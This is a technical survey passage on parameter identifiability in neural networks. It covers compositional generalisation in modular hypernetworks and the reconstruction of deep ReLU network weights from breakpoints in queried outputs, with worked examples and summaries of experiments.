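| Teacher's weight rows | No block has two colinear rows | At least one code gives a matrix W without colinear rows |
| Rank | The table a₁N₁ + … + a_hN_h has full rank | Some weighted sum of the tables Nᵢ has full rank |
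| Student's error is zero on | Training tasks with compositional and connected support | Almost every code |

Compositional support means that every module occurs in at least one training task. If a module never occurs, the student cannot learn it. A task family consists of the tasks that combine the same set of modules in varying proportions. Two families are linked if they share a module, and the support is connected if every family can be reached from every other through these links.

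The generalisation theorem also requires variety within each family. Every family must have positive probability, the all-zero code must have probability zero, and the directions of a family's codes must follow a continuous distribution.

The recovery theorem has the same shape as the theorem for a single ReLU network, with whole tables in place of weight rows. Let âᵢ and N̂ᵢ belong to the student neuron that is paired with teacher neuron i. The student can match the teacher on almost every code if and only if there are one pairing and one invertible matrix F such that:

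- aᵢ and âᵢ have the same sign for every i.
- The table âᵢN̂ᵢF equals either aᵢNᵢ or −aᵢNᵢ for every i.
- The sum of all the tables âᵢN̂ᵢF equals the sum of all the tables aᵢNᵢ.

The last statement limits sign flips much more severely than its counterpart for one task. If S is the set of flipped neurons, then combining the last two statements gives

sum of aᵢNᵢ over S = 0.

Each column of this equation belongs to one block, so the weighted rows of the flipped neurons must sum to zero in every block separately. For a single task with 16 inputs, a group of neurons can flip if 16 equations hold, but for all tasks built from six blocks, 96 must hold.

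Suppose, for instance, that one block contains the rows of the three-neuron example for a single task, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with outgoing weights of 1. These rows sum to zero, so the neurons can flip together on tasks that use only this block. If their rows in a second block are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), which sum to (2, 1), the flip fails on every task that includes the second block.

The paper's main text omits the condition on the sum and allows any combination of signs, but still describes the result as an equivalence. For ReLU, this allows too many combinations, and the version in the appendix is correct.

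Schug and colleagues also give a version for smooth activation functions, in which only the blend and the permutation remain. The activation must have infinitely many non-zero even derivatives and infinitely many non-zero odd derivatives at 0. This excludes tanh, whose even derivatives are all zero there, and GELU, whose odd derivatives are zero from the third onwards.

### A student that is right on both blocks and wrong on their sum

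A small example shows what goes wrong without connected support. The teacher has two inputs, two neurons with outgoing weights of 1, and the blocks

A = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and B = [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

The student has the same outgoing weights and stores A correctly, but it stores B with the rows swapped, as [[1, −1], [1, 1]]. It is exact on every task that uses A alone. It is also exact on every task that uses B alone, because the order of neurons in a layer doesn't affect the output.

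On the task A + B, the swap matters. At the input (0, 1), the two networks compute the following.

| | Weight rows | Totals | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (2, 1), (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Student | (2, −1), (1, 2) | −1, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 |

The student can choose a different code, but none helps. With the code (p, q), the student's weight rows are (p + q, −q) and (q, p + q). By the single-task theorem, one row must be collinear with (1, 0) and the other with (2, 1).

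If the first row is colinear with (1, 0), then q = 0 and the second row is (0, p). If the second row is colinear with (1, 0), then p + q = 0 and the first row is (0, −q). The remaining row is not colinear with (2, 1) in either case, so the student cannot represent A + B.

This teacher satisfies every condition of the generalisation theorem except the link between A and B. Neither block has colinear rows, and the columns of the table a₁N₁ + a₂N₂, (1, 1) and (2, 0), are linearly independent.

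The outgoing weights don't have to be equal for such a swap. If they were 2 and 3, the student could rescale the swapped rows to compensate. But they must have the same sign, because positive rescaling cannot turn a neuron that adds to the output into one that subtracts from it.

With several outputs, each neuron has a vector of outgoing weights, and its partner's vector must be a positive multiple of it. Because all tasks share the output layer, two neurons can swap between tasks only if their vectors point in the same direction, which random vectors almost never do. At equal width and zero error, a shared output layer with several outputs would therefore usually be enough to prevent this failure.

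### From a matching for each task to one for all

The single-task theorem applies to each training task separately, so it allows the matching to change between tasks. The proof of the generalisation theorem first shows that the matching is constant within a family.

A family of tasks that combines d modules has infinitely many codes, but there are at most 2^h·h! ways to match the neurons and choose their signs. At least one such matching must therefore hold for d tasks whose codes are linearly independent. Each neuron's row is a linear function of the code, so this matching also holds for every linear combination of those d tasks, which includes the whole family.

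Different families could still have different matchings. Comparing them requires a consistent translation between the teacher's codes and the student's, and the linear part of the network provides one. As in the single-task case, f(x) − f(−x) is the dot product of x with the sum of the weighted rows aᵢwᵢ. That sum equals Pz, where P = a₁N₁ + … + a_hN_h, and the student's sum is P̂ẑ, where P̂ is the corresponding table.

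The two sums must agree on every task. P has full rank and the training codes span all M dimensions, so P̂ also has full rank and the equation P̂ẑ = Pz determines ẑ. The student's code is therefore Fz, with the same matrix F for all families.

Suppose two families share module 3. The code for module 3 alone is a limiting case of both families, even if no training task uses it, and F assigns it one student code. If the families paired neurons differently, some student neuron's row for that code would be colinear with the rows of two different teacher neurons. Those two rows would then be colinear with each other, but the theorem assumes that no block has colinear rows. If only the signs differed, a teacher row would equal its own negative and so be zero, which the assumption also excludes.

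Families that share a module therefore have the same matching. Because the support is connected, this matching extends from family to family until it covers all the modules. The student is then exact on any combination of modules, including those that never occurred in training.

### Six modules and a missing link

Schug and colleagues illustrate connected support with six modules, where a fifth task family links two otherwise separate groups. One arrangement of this kind starts with four families:

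- modules 1 and 2
- modules 2 and 3
- modules 4 and 5
- modules 5 and 6

Every module occurs, so the support is compositional. Module 2 links the families of modules 1 to 3, so those modules share one matching, and module 5 does the same for modules 4 to 6. But the student may order its neurons differently for the two groups, and it can then fail on a task that combines modules 2 and 5, as the smaller student did on A + B.

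A fifth family with modules 3 and 4 removes this freedom. The student does not need to be trained on modules 2 and 5 together, because the chain of overlaps determines how their rows line up.

The theorem also has a version for finitely many tasks. For a family of d modules, d + 1 tasks drawn at random from the family are enough with probability one. Five families of two modules each therefore need 15 tasks in total.

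Each family needs the extra task if nothing else constrains it. With two modules and two tasks, the student can use a different order for each task, as it did for A and B. The third task's code is a linear combination of the first two, and the student's codes satisfy the same linear relation. If the matching were not the same for all three tasks, rows from different teacher neurons would have to satisfy an exact equation that random codes almost surely violate.

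A chain that links M modules in overlapping pairs has M − 1 families and needs 3(M − 1) tasks. For 20 modules, that is 57 tasks, although there are more than a million possible sets of modules. This reduces the number of tasks, not the amount of data per task.

### Measuring recovery when the teacher is known

To test the theory, Schug and colleagues trained students on random ReLU teachers with six modules, 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and four outputs. They stopped training once the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷, then estimated F by regressing the student's codes on the teacher's.

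Their measure of recovery, module alignment, takes the largest absolute cosine similarity between each teacher neuron's table Nᵢ and the student tables N̂ⱼF. The score is the lowest of these values over all teacher neurons, so a student that misses one neuron gets a low score even if it recovers the other 15. A score of 1 means the student has recovered the blocks up to an invertible blend.

The training sets with connected and disconnected support had the same number of tasks. In the discrete version, each had 12 tasks, made up of the six single modules and six pairs. The connected set paired neighbouring modules around a ring, while the disconnected set used only pairs within modules 1 to 3 and within modules 4 to 6. Alignment was high with connected support and noticeably lower without it. The same happened when tasks mixed modules in continuously varying proportions.

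This agrees with the prediction, but the proof's explanation may not apply here. With four shared outputs, students of equal width and zero error could hardly have reordered their neurons between tasks. Extra neurons are a more likely cause, since the researchers found that training usually needs a student slightly wider than the teacher. Such a student can use one neuron for a teacher neuron's role in modules 1 to 3 and another for its role in modules 4 to 6. It fits both groups, but on a task that combines them, it applies ReLU to the two parts separately instead of to their sum.

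Extra capacity can cause failures even when the support is connected. Schug and colleagues construct an example from a teacher with one neuron, whose rows in three blocks are p, q and r. The training families combine modules 1 and 2, and modules 2 and 3. The student has three neurons:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | p | q | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | q | r | 1 |
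| Neuron 3 | 0 | q | 0 | −1 |

When module 3 is absent, neurons 2 and 3 cancel, and neuron 1 computes the right answer. When module 1 is absent, neurons 1 and 3 cancel instead. When all three modules are present, the neurons don't cancel properly. For an input with p·x = 1, q·x = −1 and r·x = 1, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. If p, q and r are linearly independent, no other code helps, because no student neuron can produce a row collinear with p + q + r.

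In the experiments, students slightly larger than the teacher recovered the modules best. With discrete tasks, alignment fell noticeably once the student had more than 8 times the teacher's width and more than twice its number of modules. When both were 16 or 32 times the teacher's, average alignment was between 0.67 and 0.85. Changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not prevent this decline.

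The limit on modules may reflect the number of training tasks. The training set has 12 discrete tasks, twice the teacher's six modules. A student with 12 modules can give each task its own module and learn nothing about what the tasks have in common.

With continuous tasks, extra width and extra modules did no apparent harm. But continuous tasks do not exclude solutions like the three-neuron student above, which also fits every continuous mixture in its two training families. Schug and colleagues attribute the good results to a helpful bias in the training process, which the theorems do not cover.

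### Generalising to new combinations from limited data

In a harder experiment, the teacher's modules generate the weights of several layers, and each task activates up to K of the M modules. The student receives only 256 input-output pairs from each task before predicting outputs for new inputs. The researchers withheld a quarter of the possible module combinations from training and compared four models with similar numbers of parameters.

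Two of the models were hypernetworks, one linear like the teacher and one that used a nonlinear network to turn codes into weights. The others, MAML and ANIL, were standard meta-learning methods, which learn from many tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one. MAML learns starting values for all the weights and adjusts them all for each task, while ANIL adjusts only the output layer.

Accuracy is the percentage of inputs for which the model's largest output is in the same position as the teacher's. The accuracies for eight modules were as follows.

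| Model | K = 1, seen | K = 1, withheld | K = 2, seen | K = 2, withheld | K = 4, seen | K = 4, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear hypernetwork | 87.9 | 26.7 | 90.1 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 95.7 | 26.9 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| ANIL | 66.0 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| MAML | 65.2 | 47.4 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 62.8 |

The K = 1 columns give the clearest evidence that connected support matters. The hypernetworks were trained on every module and did well on the combinations included in training, but their accuracy collapsed on the withheld ones. Combinations can be withheld even at K = 1 because different layers of the teacher can use different modules. Training on tasks that added two modules together was enough to restore most of the accuracy.

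Schug and colleagues conclude that modular architectures generalise compositionally and that ANIL and MAML do not. The results for K = 2 and K = 4 support the first claim better than the second. ANIL and MAML were almost as accurate on withheld combinations as on familiar ones, but they fitted all the tasks poorly, so these results give little evidence about whether they could recombine what they had learned.

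The researchers also trained a linear decoder to predict the teacher's code from the student's. It predicted the codes of withheld tasks almost perfectly when the support was compositional and connected, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the support was disconnected. The decoder also worked for the nonlinear hypernetwork, even though the theorem does not apply to it.

Recovering the codes in this sense did not guarantee good performance on larger combinations. After training on at most two of the eight modules at a time, the nonlinear hypernetwork was 95.9% accurate on withheld pairs, 77.8% on sets of four and 33.1% on all eight. The corresponding figures for the linear one were 87.5%, 82.6% and 60.6%. An exact student would have been accurate on all of these combinations. In preliminary experiments, taking more optimisation steps to infer a task's code appeared to help somewhat, so part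 of the difficulty seems to be finding the right code.

Two further experiments used tasks not generated by a hypernetwork. In one, an agent collected coloured objects in a small grid world, and each task was a sum of at most three of eight sets of colour preferences. The hypernetworks predicted the values of the agent's actions on new combinations with less error than ANIL and MAML. The hypernetworks' error increased when the preferences were split into separate clusters during training, although the number of combinations was similar.

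In the other, the agent had to reach a target object in a maze and interact with it. A goal specified one of five mazes, five objects, two interactions and four quadrants, which gives 200 goals. The hypernetworks again did better on withheld goals, but lost more accuracy than ANIL and MAML when training excluded one quadrant entirely. These tasks have no true weight blocks to recover, so the results concern only generalisation.

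### Do networks need explicit modules?

Schug and colleagues describe parameter identification as necessary and sufficient for compositional generalisation. Their theorems establish this for students with the teacher's architecture. Two of them later showed that a network with no weight blocks that could correspond to the teacher's can still generalise to new combinations.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same kind of teacher. Each network received the input with a description of the task and used the same weights for every task. Generalisation to withheld tasks improved with more training tasks and larger networks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

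They tried six ways of describing a task to networks trained on 16 modules, with up to three modules per task. The table shows R² scores for three of them, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Task description | Performance on withheld tasks | Code decoded from the description | Code decoded from the third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language instruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
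| Code scrambled by an invertible network | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

A linear decoder could recover the code from the hidden layer but not from the examples. The network had therefore computed the code in a linearly decodable form, much as the student's code in the recovery theorem is a linear function of the teacher's. However, the decoder finds a representation of the task, not a set of weights that implements each module.

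Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a moderately sized network of this kind exists. For codes and inputs in a bounded range, a ReLU network can approximate the teacher to within ε with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to 1/√ε + M, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. The theorem does not show that training finds this compact solution. Coverage still matters too, and for this kind of teacher Redhardt and colleagues list connected support as a requirement in addition to the occurrence of every module.

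Experiments on images also show that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27–95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. Training on more combinations helped even when the dataset stayed the same size, whereas adding more examples of familiar combinations did not solve the problem.

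The number of training tasks needed depends on how the tasks combine their parts. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers the D^T possible tasks made of T successive steps with D options each. Under its identifiability assumptions, a suitable learner trained on about D·ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks generalises to the rest with high probability. For ten options and five steps, that is 86 tasks out of 100,000. The result does not depend on aligning neurons across blocks, because the options act one after another instead of merging into one weight matrix.

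Research in 2026 extended these questions to language models and to hypernetworks that read examples. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions under which the hidden structure behind written reasoning is identifiable, and shows that these conditions imply generalisation to new combinations. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, measure how consistently a network's internal activations respond when one component of the input changes. They prove that a high consistency score limits how much worse the network does on new combinations than on familiar ones.

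*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tests a hypernetwork that generates a network's weights from a few examples of a puzzle. In one test, training included mirroring a row of cells and filling in cells, but never one followed by the other. A hypernetwork that was also told which task it was facing did better on familiar tasks but worse on new combinations than one given only the examples.

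## Recovering a deep ReLU network from its breakpoints

The modules to recover here are again single neurons. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each neuron puts a crease in the function along a hyperplane. The creases from neurons in later layers bend wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. These bends make recovery harder, because an observer has to work out which pieces of crease belong to the same neuron. They also make it possible to recover more than one layer, because an observer can tell from a bend which of two neurons comes first and how strongly it feeds the other.

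### A crease that bends

One example is a 2-2-1-1 network, which has two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer, one in the second and one output. The first-layer neurons output A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₂). Neuron C in the second layer has the total A + 2B − 2 before its ReLU, and the network outputs ReLU(A + 2B − 2).

Neuron A switches between active and inactive at the vertical line x₁ = 0, and neuron B does so at the horizontal line x₂ = 0. These lines cut the plane into four quadrants, and C's total is linear in each.

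| Quadrant | C's total | Where C switches |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | x₁ − 2 | On the vertical ray down from (2, 0) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | On the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | 2x₂ − 2 | On the horizontal ray left from (0, 1) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | −2 | Nowhere |

C's boundary runs straight up from the bottom of the page to (2, 0), turns left along a slanted segment up to (0, 1), and then continues horizontally to the left. This broken line is C's bent hyperplane. With three inputs, it would be a surface of flat pieces joined along straight edges.

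The boundaries of A, B and C divide the plane into seven regions. Within each region, every neuron stays either on or off, so the network is linear. But an observer sees only four linear pieces, because the output is zero in all four regions where C is inactive. Parts of the first-layer lines are therefore invisible. The line x₂ = 0 leaves a crease only to the right of x₁ = 2, and the line x₁ = 0 only above x₂ = 1.

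### Where creases are visible

The gradient of the output, which lists its slopes in the input directions, jumps when an input crosses a neuron's boundary. For a network with one output, the formula that Grillo and Montúfar derive amounts to the following, if the crossing switches the neuron on:

change in gradient = (gradient of the neuron's total) × (response of the output to the neuron).

The response is a sum over all routes from the neuron to the output that pass only through active neurons, and each route contributes the product of its weights. In the example, A's only route to the output passes through C, so the response is 1 where C is active and 0 elsewhere. This is why part of A's line is missing.

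A second neuron in the second layer makes the missing parts visible. Let neuron D have the total 3 − A − B, and let the output be

f = ReLU(A + 2B − 2) − ReLU(3 − A − B).

If C is inactive, A + 2B is at most 2, so A + B is also at most 2 and D is active. The network now has ten regions, and its formula changes across every boundary. Crossing x₁ = 0 from left to right raises the slope in x₁ by 1 below x₂ = 1, where only D is active, by 2 between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 3, where both C and D are active, and by 1 above x₂ = 3, where only C is active. In a network with one hidden layer, the change would be the same all along the line.

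Phuong and Lampert call a network transparent if every hidden layer has at least one active neuron at every relevant input. The creases of earlier neurons then show through the later layers. Grillo and Montúfar require transparency only from the second hidden layer onwards, which is enough to keep the creases visible. The example meets this weaker requirement, although A and B are both inactive in the lower left quadrant.

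Transparency would not help if the contributions of several active routes cancelled exactly. Grillo and Montúfar exclude such cancellations in their definition of a generic setting, and they prove that a crease in a generic network vanishes only where some layer has no active neuron. Neighbouring regions therefore always have different formulas in a generic network with transparent later layers. Much of the work on recovery relies on this property, called the Linear Regions Assumption.

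### How bends reveal the order of layers

C's boundary bends at (2, 0) because B feeds into C. The boundary is perpendicular to the gradient of C's total, which is (1, 0) below the line x₂ = 0 and (1, 2) above it. B's own boundary goes straight through the same point, since B's total does not depend on C. Two neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, so their boundaries cross without bending, as those of A and B do at the origin.

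Rolnick and Körding turn this observation into a theorem. In all but a negligible set of networks that satisfy the Linear Regions Assumption, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. An observer can therefore tell from any crossing of two boundaries which neuron is in the earlier layer, or that both are in the same layer.

The dependency graph collects this information, with one vertex for each boundary and an arrow from one boundary to another if the second bends at the first. In the example with four hidden neurons, the arrows are A → C, A → D, B → C and B → D. Phuong and Lampert introduced the graph for transparent networks, with a separate vertex for each flat piece of a boundary. Grillo and Montúfar extended it to generic networks that need not be transparent and joined the pieces that an observer can trace to the same neuron.

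They also show that in every generic network that computes the same function, whatever its architecture, each arrow in the graph leads from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in a later layer. So no generic network with a single hidden layer can compute the example's function, however wide it is. More generally, a chain of L boundaries, each bending at the one before, requires at least L hidden layers.

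The order can be recovered even where a crease is partly invisible. In the 2-2-1-1 network, three visible creases meet at (2, 0) instead of four. Two of them border the region where the output is constant. The third runs to the right and separates the regions where the output is x₁ − 2 and x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. In a generic network, the crease at such a point that doesn't border the constant region always belongs to the earlier neuron, which here is B.

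But the order is not always recoverable. If two boundaries never cross, there is no bend to compare, and Phuong and Lampert show an arrangement with so few crossings that a flat crease could come from either the first layer or the second. Non-generic weights cause a different problem. Grillo and Montúfar consider the function

min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)),

whose creases are three rays that start at (1, 0). For each ray they find a parameter setting in which a first-layer neuron makes that ray and second-layer neurons make the other two. One of the settings uses A and B as before and outputs ReLU(A − 2B − 1) − ReLU(A − B − 1). Below x₂ = 0 its two second-layer neurons have identical totals and cancel completely, a coincidence that a generic setting rules out.

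### Reconstructing the network from queries

Rolnick and Körding use these facts to reconstruct a network whose outputs they can query at any input. Their method first looks for breakpoints along lines. In the example with four hidden neurons, the output along the line x₂ = 2 stays at 1 until x₁ = 0, rises to 3 at x₁ = 1, and then keeps rising at half the slope. The line therefore crosses boundaries at (0, 2) and (1, 2).

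The algorithm finds these points with a method much like binary search, comparing the average slopes between neighbouring test points and adding new points wherever the slopes differ. Rolnick and Körding use long lines that pass far from the origin, because boundaries are closer together near the origin and easier to confuse there.

Near each breakpoint the boundary is flat, so a few more breakpoints close by determine its direction. At (0, 2) this gives the line x₁ = 0, and at (1, 2) it gives x₁ + x₂ = 3. The algorithm then extends each line far past the original point and checks whether the breakpoints continue. Breakpoints continue along x₁ = 0, for example at (0, −4), but the output has none at (5, −2), which lies on x₁ + x₂ = 3. So x₁ = 0 belongs to a first-layer neuron, while the other boundary bends and belongs to a neuron in a later layer.

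Searching along other lines reveals x₂ = 0, the second boundary that stays flat. The number of flat boundaries gives the width of the first layer, and their equations give each neuron's weight row and bias up to a non-zero factor. Positive rescaling accounts for the factor's size, but its sign still matters because it determines on which side of the boundary the neuron is active.

To recover C, the algorithm follows its boundary across the first-layer lines. Just below (2, 0), the boundary is vertical, so the gradient of C's total points along (1, 0). Its length is arbitrary, so set it to 1. Just above, the gradient points along (1, 2), with an unknown length factor c. Only B switches at this point, so the difference must be a multiple of B's row:

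c·(1, 2) − (1, 0) = w·(0, 1).

The first coordinate gives c = 1 and the second gives w = 2, the weight from B to C. The same calculation at (0, 1) gives a weight of 1 from A to C. Since the total must be zero at (2, 0), the bias is −2. The two weights and the bias match C's true parameters up to a common factor, whose sign is not yet determined.

The bends also determine the signs in the first layer. To the left of x₁ = 0, C's boundary is horizontal, so A has no influence there and must be inactive. With more neurons, the signs are harder to find by inspection, but Rolnick and Körding show that they solve a system of linear equations, which generally has more equations than unknowns.

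In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats these steps layer by layer. It uses the layers it has already recovered to predict where a newly found boundary should next meet a known one. If the boundary is not at the predicted point, it must have bent earlier, at the boundary of a neuron not yet found. It therefore belongs to a deeper layer, and the algorithm sets it aside.

This procedure determines the signs in each layer from the boundaries of the next. It can't do this for the last hidden layer, because the output has no activation function and so creates no boundaries. Rolnick and Körding state their theorem without an exception for this layer. Grillo and Montúfar restate it to allow that the sign of each neuron in the last hidden layer may be wrong, and Ramakrishnan's triangle example from the section on one hidden layer shows that these signs can be ambiguous. For generic weights, the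 output's slopes determine them. In the example, flipping C would change the output by 2 − A − 2B, flipping D by 3 − A − B, and flipping both by 5 − 2A − 3B. Adjusting the output bias can't undo any of these changes, because each depends on A and B.

### Assumptions, cost and experiments

Besides the Linear Regions Assumption, the theorem requires the boundaries of each pair of connected neurons to cross. The example satisfies this, since C's boundary meets the first-layer lines at (2, 0) and (0, 1), and D's meets them at (3, 0) and (0, 3). If two boundaries never cross, the method cannot find the weight between their neurons, and sometimes the function does not determine that weight. When only some crossings are missing, the algorithm still recovers the weights between neurons whose boundaries do cross.

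For the first layer, Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries to grow in proportion to

(number of inputs) × (total number of neurons) × log(width of the first layer).

The logarithm comes from the number of search lines needed to cross every first-layer hyperplane. Each line crosses a number of boundaries roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and fitting a hyperplane at each crossing takes a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, this gives about 36,000 queries times an unknown constant, while the first layer has 7,850 weights and biases. In deeper layers, the number of queries depends on how the boundaries intersect, and in favourable cases it is proportional to the number of parameters.

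The experiments used small networks. Some had random weights, and others were trained on either MNIST images of handwritten digits or 1,000 random points with arbitrary labels, which they had to memorise. When the researchers varied the width of the first layer, they kept all other hidden layers at ten neurons. The algorithm recovered first-layer weights and biases very accurately, and the number of queries grew linearly with the number of neurons in that layer. According to Rolnick and Körding, no earlier work had recovered even the first layer of a fully connected network with two hidden layers.

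The test on second layers used networks with ten neurons in the first layer. The algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights but estimated the rest accurately. The experiments did not cover third or later layers, for which the only evidence is the theorem.

The method also fails if noise is added to the outputs, because it relies on detecting exact changes of slope. It does not apply to networks with pooling layers, which summarise groups of neighbouring values and create breakpoints of their own. It can handle convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image, but it treats every position as a separate neuron and so needs far more queries. Rolnick and Körding expect the method to work with skip connections after slight modifications.

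Rolnick and Körding credit Milli and colleagues (2019) and Jagielski and colleagues (2019) with showing that region boundaries can be used to recover networks with one hidden layer. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues treated recovering a network from queries as a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) write in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that this approach recovers the parameters of certain networks up to permutation and scaling. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) names scalability and complex architectures as weaknesses of Rolnick and Körding's algorithm.

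### Which architectures have recoverable settings

Rolnick and Körding's theorem applies to any network with enough visible crossings, but it does not show which architectures contain such networks. Several existence theorems address that question, differing in the widths they allow and the rival settings they exclude.

Phuong and Lampert study single-output networks in which every earlier layer has at least two neurons and no layer is wider than the one before it. They construct a transparent network in which every first-layer hyperplane starts a chain of bends through all the later hidden layers. A neuron in a later layer can also make a flat crease, but too few layers remain after it for a chain of that length. The hyperplanes that start full-length chains must therefore belong to the first layer. Once the first layer is removed, the same argument identifies the second layer, and so on.

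Phuong and Lampert's theorem requires knowing the function only on a bounded open set of inputs. It does not show that typical parameter settings are recoverable, and Phuong and Lampert suggest that typical networks may not have well-connected dependency graphs.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, by Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, gives conditions that apply to particular networks instead of constructing a special one. The function need only be known on some set of inputs, and the conditions must hold at every hidden layer:

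- The layer's weight rows are linearly independent.
- Each neuron switches somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reach the layer.
- Wherever a neuron switches, the output responds to it.
- Within that set of values, the creases made by later layers never add up to a complete hyperplane, which an observer could mistake for one of this layer's.

The second condition matters because a breakpoint outside the observed inputs cannot be detected from the outputs, as with |x| on a bounded interval. If two networks of the same architecture satisfy all four conditions and agree on the chosen inputs, their parameters are the same up to permutation and positive rescaling, so they agree on all other inputs too. The example with four hidden neurons satisfies the conditions on the whole plane, so any other 2-2-2-1 network that satisfies them and computes the same function is a permuted and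 rescaled copy.

The first condition rules out any hidden layer wider than the one before it, so the theorem is limited to much the same network shapes as Phuong and Lampert's. It also excludes fewer alternative networks than theirs, because a second network that violates one of the conditions could still compute the same function.

Phuong and Lampert conjectured that their own theorem fails for architectures that widen. Grigsby and colleagues obtained a result for many of these architectures, those in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. They construct a network in which the boundaries of neurons in adjacent layers always cross, so that Rolnick and Körding's theorem applies. Their main tool is a hyperplane with positive weights and a negative bias, which meets every ray that starts at the origin and stays among non-negative values. Because ReLU outputs are never negative,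 the boundary this hyperplane creates can be made to cross all the boundaries of the previous layer. Small changes to the weights preserve the crossings, so the theorem applies to a set of parameter settings with positive volume.

Grillo and Montúfar point out a gap in this argument. The boundaries do cross, but a later layer may be entirely inactive near a crossing, which makes the crossing undetectable from the output. They give an example of this with two neurons in every layer. A further argument is needed to exclude rivals that do not satisfy Rolnick and Körding's geometric conditions. Grillo and Montúfar's own theorem fills both gaps and covers more architectures.

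| Result | Widths | Rivals excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert | Layers never widen, each has at least two neurons, one output | All "general" networks, which means almost all |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Hidden layers never widen | Networks that satisfy the same four conditions |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Hidden layers at least as wide as the input | Networks that satisfy the same geometric conditions, in Grillo and Montúfar's reading |
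| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden layers have width at least two | All |

Phuong and Lampert's theorem covers a 4-3-2-1 network but not a 2-5-3-1 network, while Grigsby and colleagues' theorem covers only the second of these. A 3-4-2-2-1 network first widens and then becomes narrower than its input. Grigsby and colleagues listed this shape as unresolved, and only Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers it.

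### Building a network with enough visible crossings

Grillo and Montúfar begin with a bounded region of inputs and choose first-layer hyperplanes that are almost parallel, so that they cut the region into slabs without crossing inside it. One neuron is oriented opposite to the others, so at least one neuron is active at every input in the region.

The boundaries of the second-layer neurons have to cross all of these hyperplanes. If the first layer has n neurons, choosing one point on each of the n hyperplanes and computing the first layer's outputs there gives n points in an n-dimensional space. For this arrangement, exactly one hyperplane passes through all of them. Its corresponding boundary in the input space crosses every first-layer hyperplane. The second-layer neurons use slightly shifted and tilted copies of this hyperplane, again with one facing the other way. The construction then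 repeats inside one of the slabs, where the first layer is linear, until it reaches the last hidden layer.

The resulting network has visible crossings between all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Any other generic setting that computes the same function must have them too, because the visible creases and their bends are properties of the function. Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction therefore applies to both settings and gives the same answer. Genericity removes the sign ambiguity in the last hidden layer, so the constructed setting is identifiable among generic settings. The 2-2-2-1 example is also identifiable among generic settings by the same theorem, because it is generic and has all the necessary crossings. Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to exclude the remaining, non-generic settings that could compute the same function.

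### Functional dimension

The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. For a given parameter setting and a finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the output at each input with respect to each parameter form a matrix. The functional dimension is the highest rank this matrix can have across all parameter settings and finite sets of inputs.

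A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 2 × 3 = 6 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and 1 output bias, or 13 parameters in total. Each hidden neuron allows one positive rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged, so the parameters can change the function in at most 13 − 3 = 10 independent ways. Permuting the neurons does not reduce this number, because it swaps between separate parameter settings instead of varying them continuously.

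Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two reaches this maximum, so that

functional dimension = number of parameters − number of hidden neurons.

The 2-2-2-1 example has 15 parameters and four hidden neurons, so the functional dimension of its architecture is 15 − 4 = 11. The formula gives the highest rank that an architecture's parameter settings can reach, and some settings may have a lower rank.

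Even the highest possible rank does not guarantee that a setting is identifiable, because rank only measures local behaviour. However, a dimension count shows that most functions computed by the constructed settings cannot be computed by any non-generic setting. Non-generic settings satisfy special polynomial equations, so they form a set of lower dimension even after accounting for rescaling. The functions they compute therefore have lower dimension than the architecture's functions as a whole, while the functions computed by the constructed settings have full dimension. Restricting the constructed settings to a small region whose functions no non-generic setting can compute makes every setting in that region identifiable among all settings of the architecture.

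### What "most" refers to

The "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, refers to architectures rather than choices of weights. Each architecture that the theorem covers has an open set of identifiable weight settings, so weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution are identifiable with positive probability, but that probability could be 0.9 or one in a billion.

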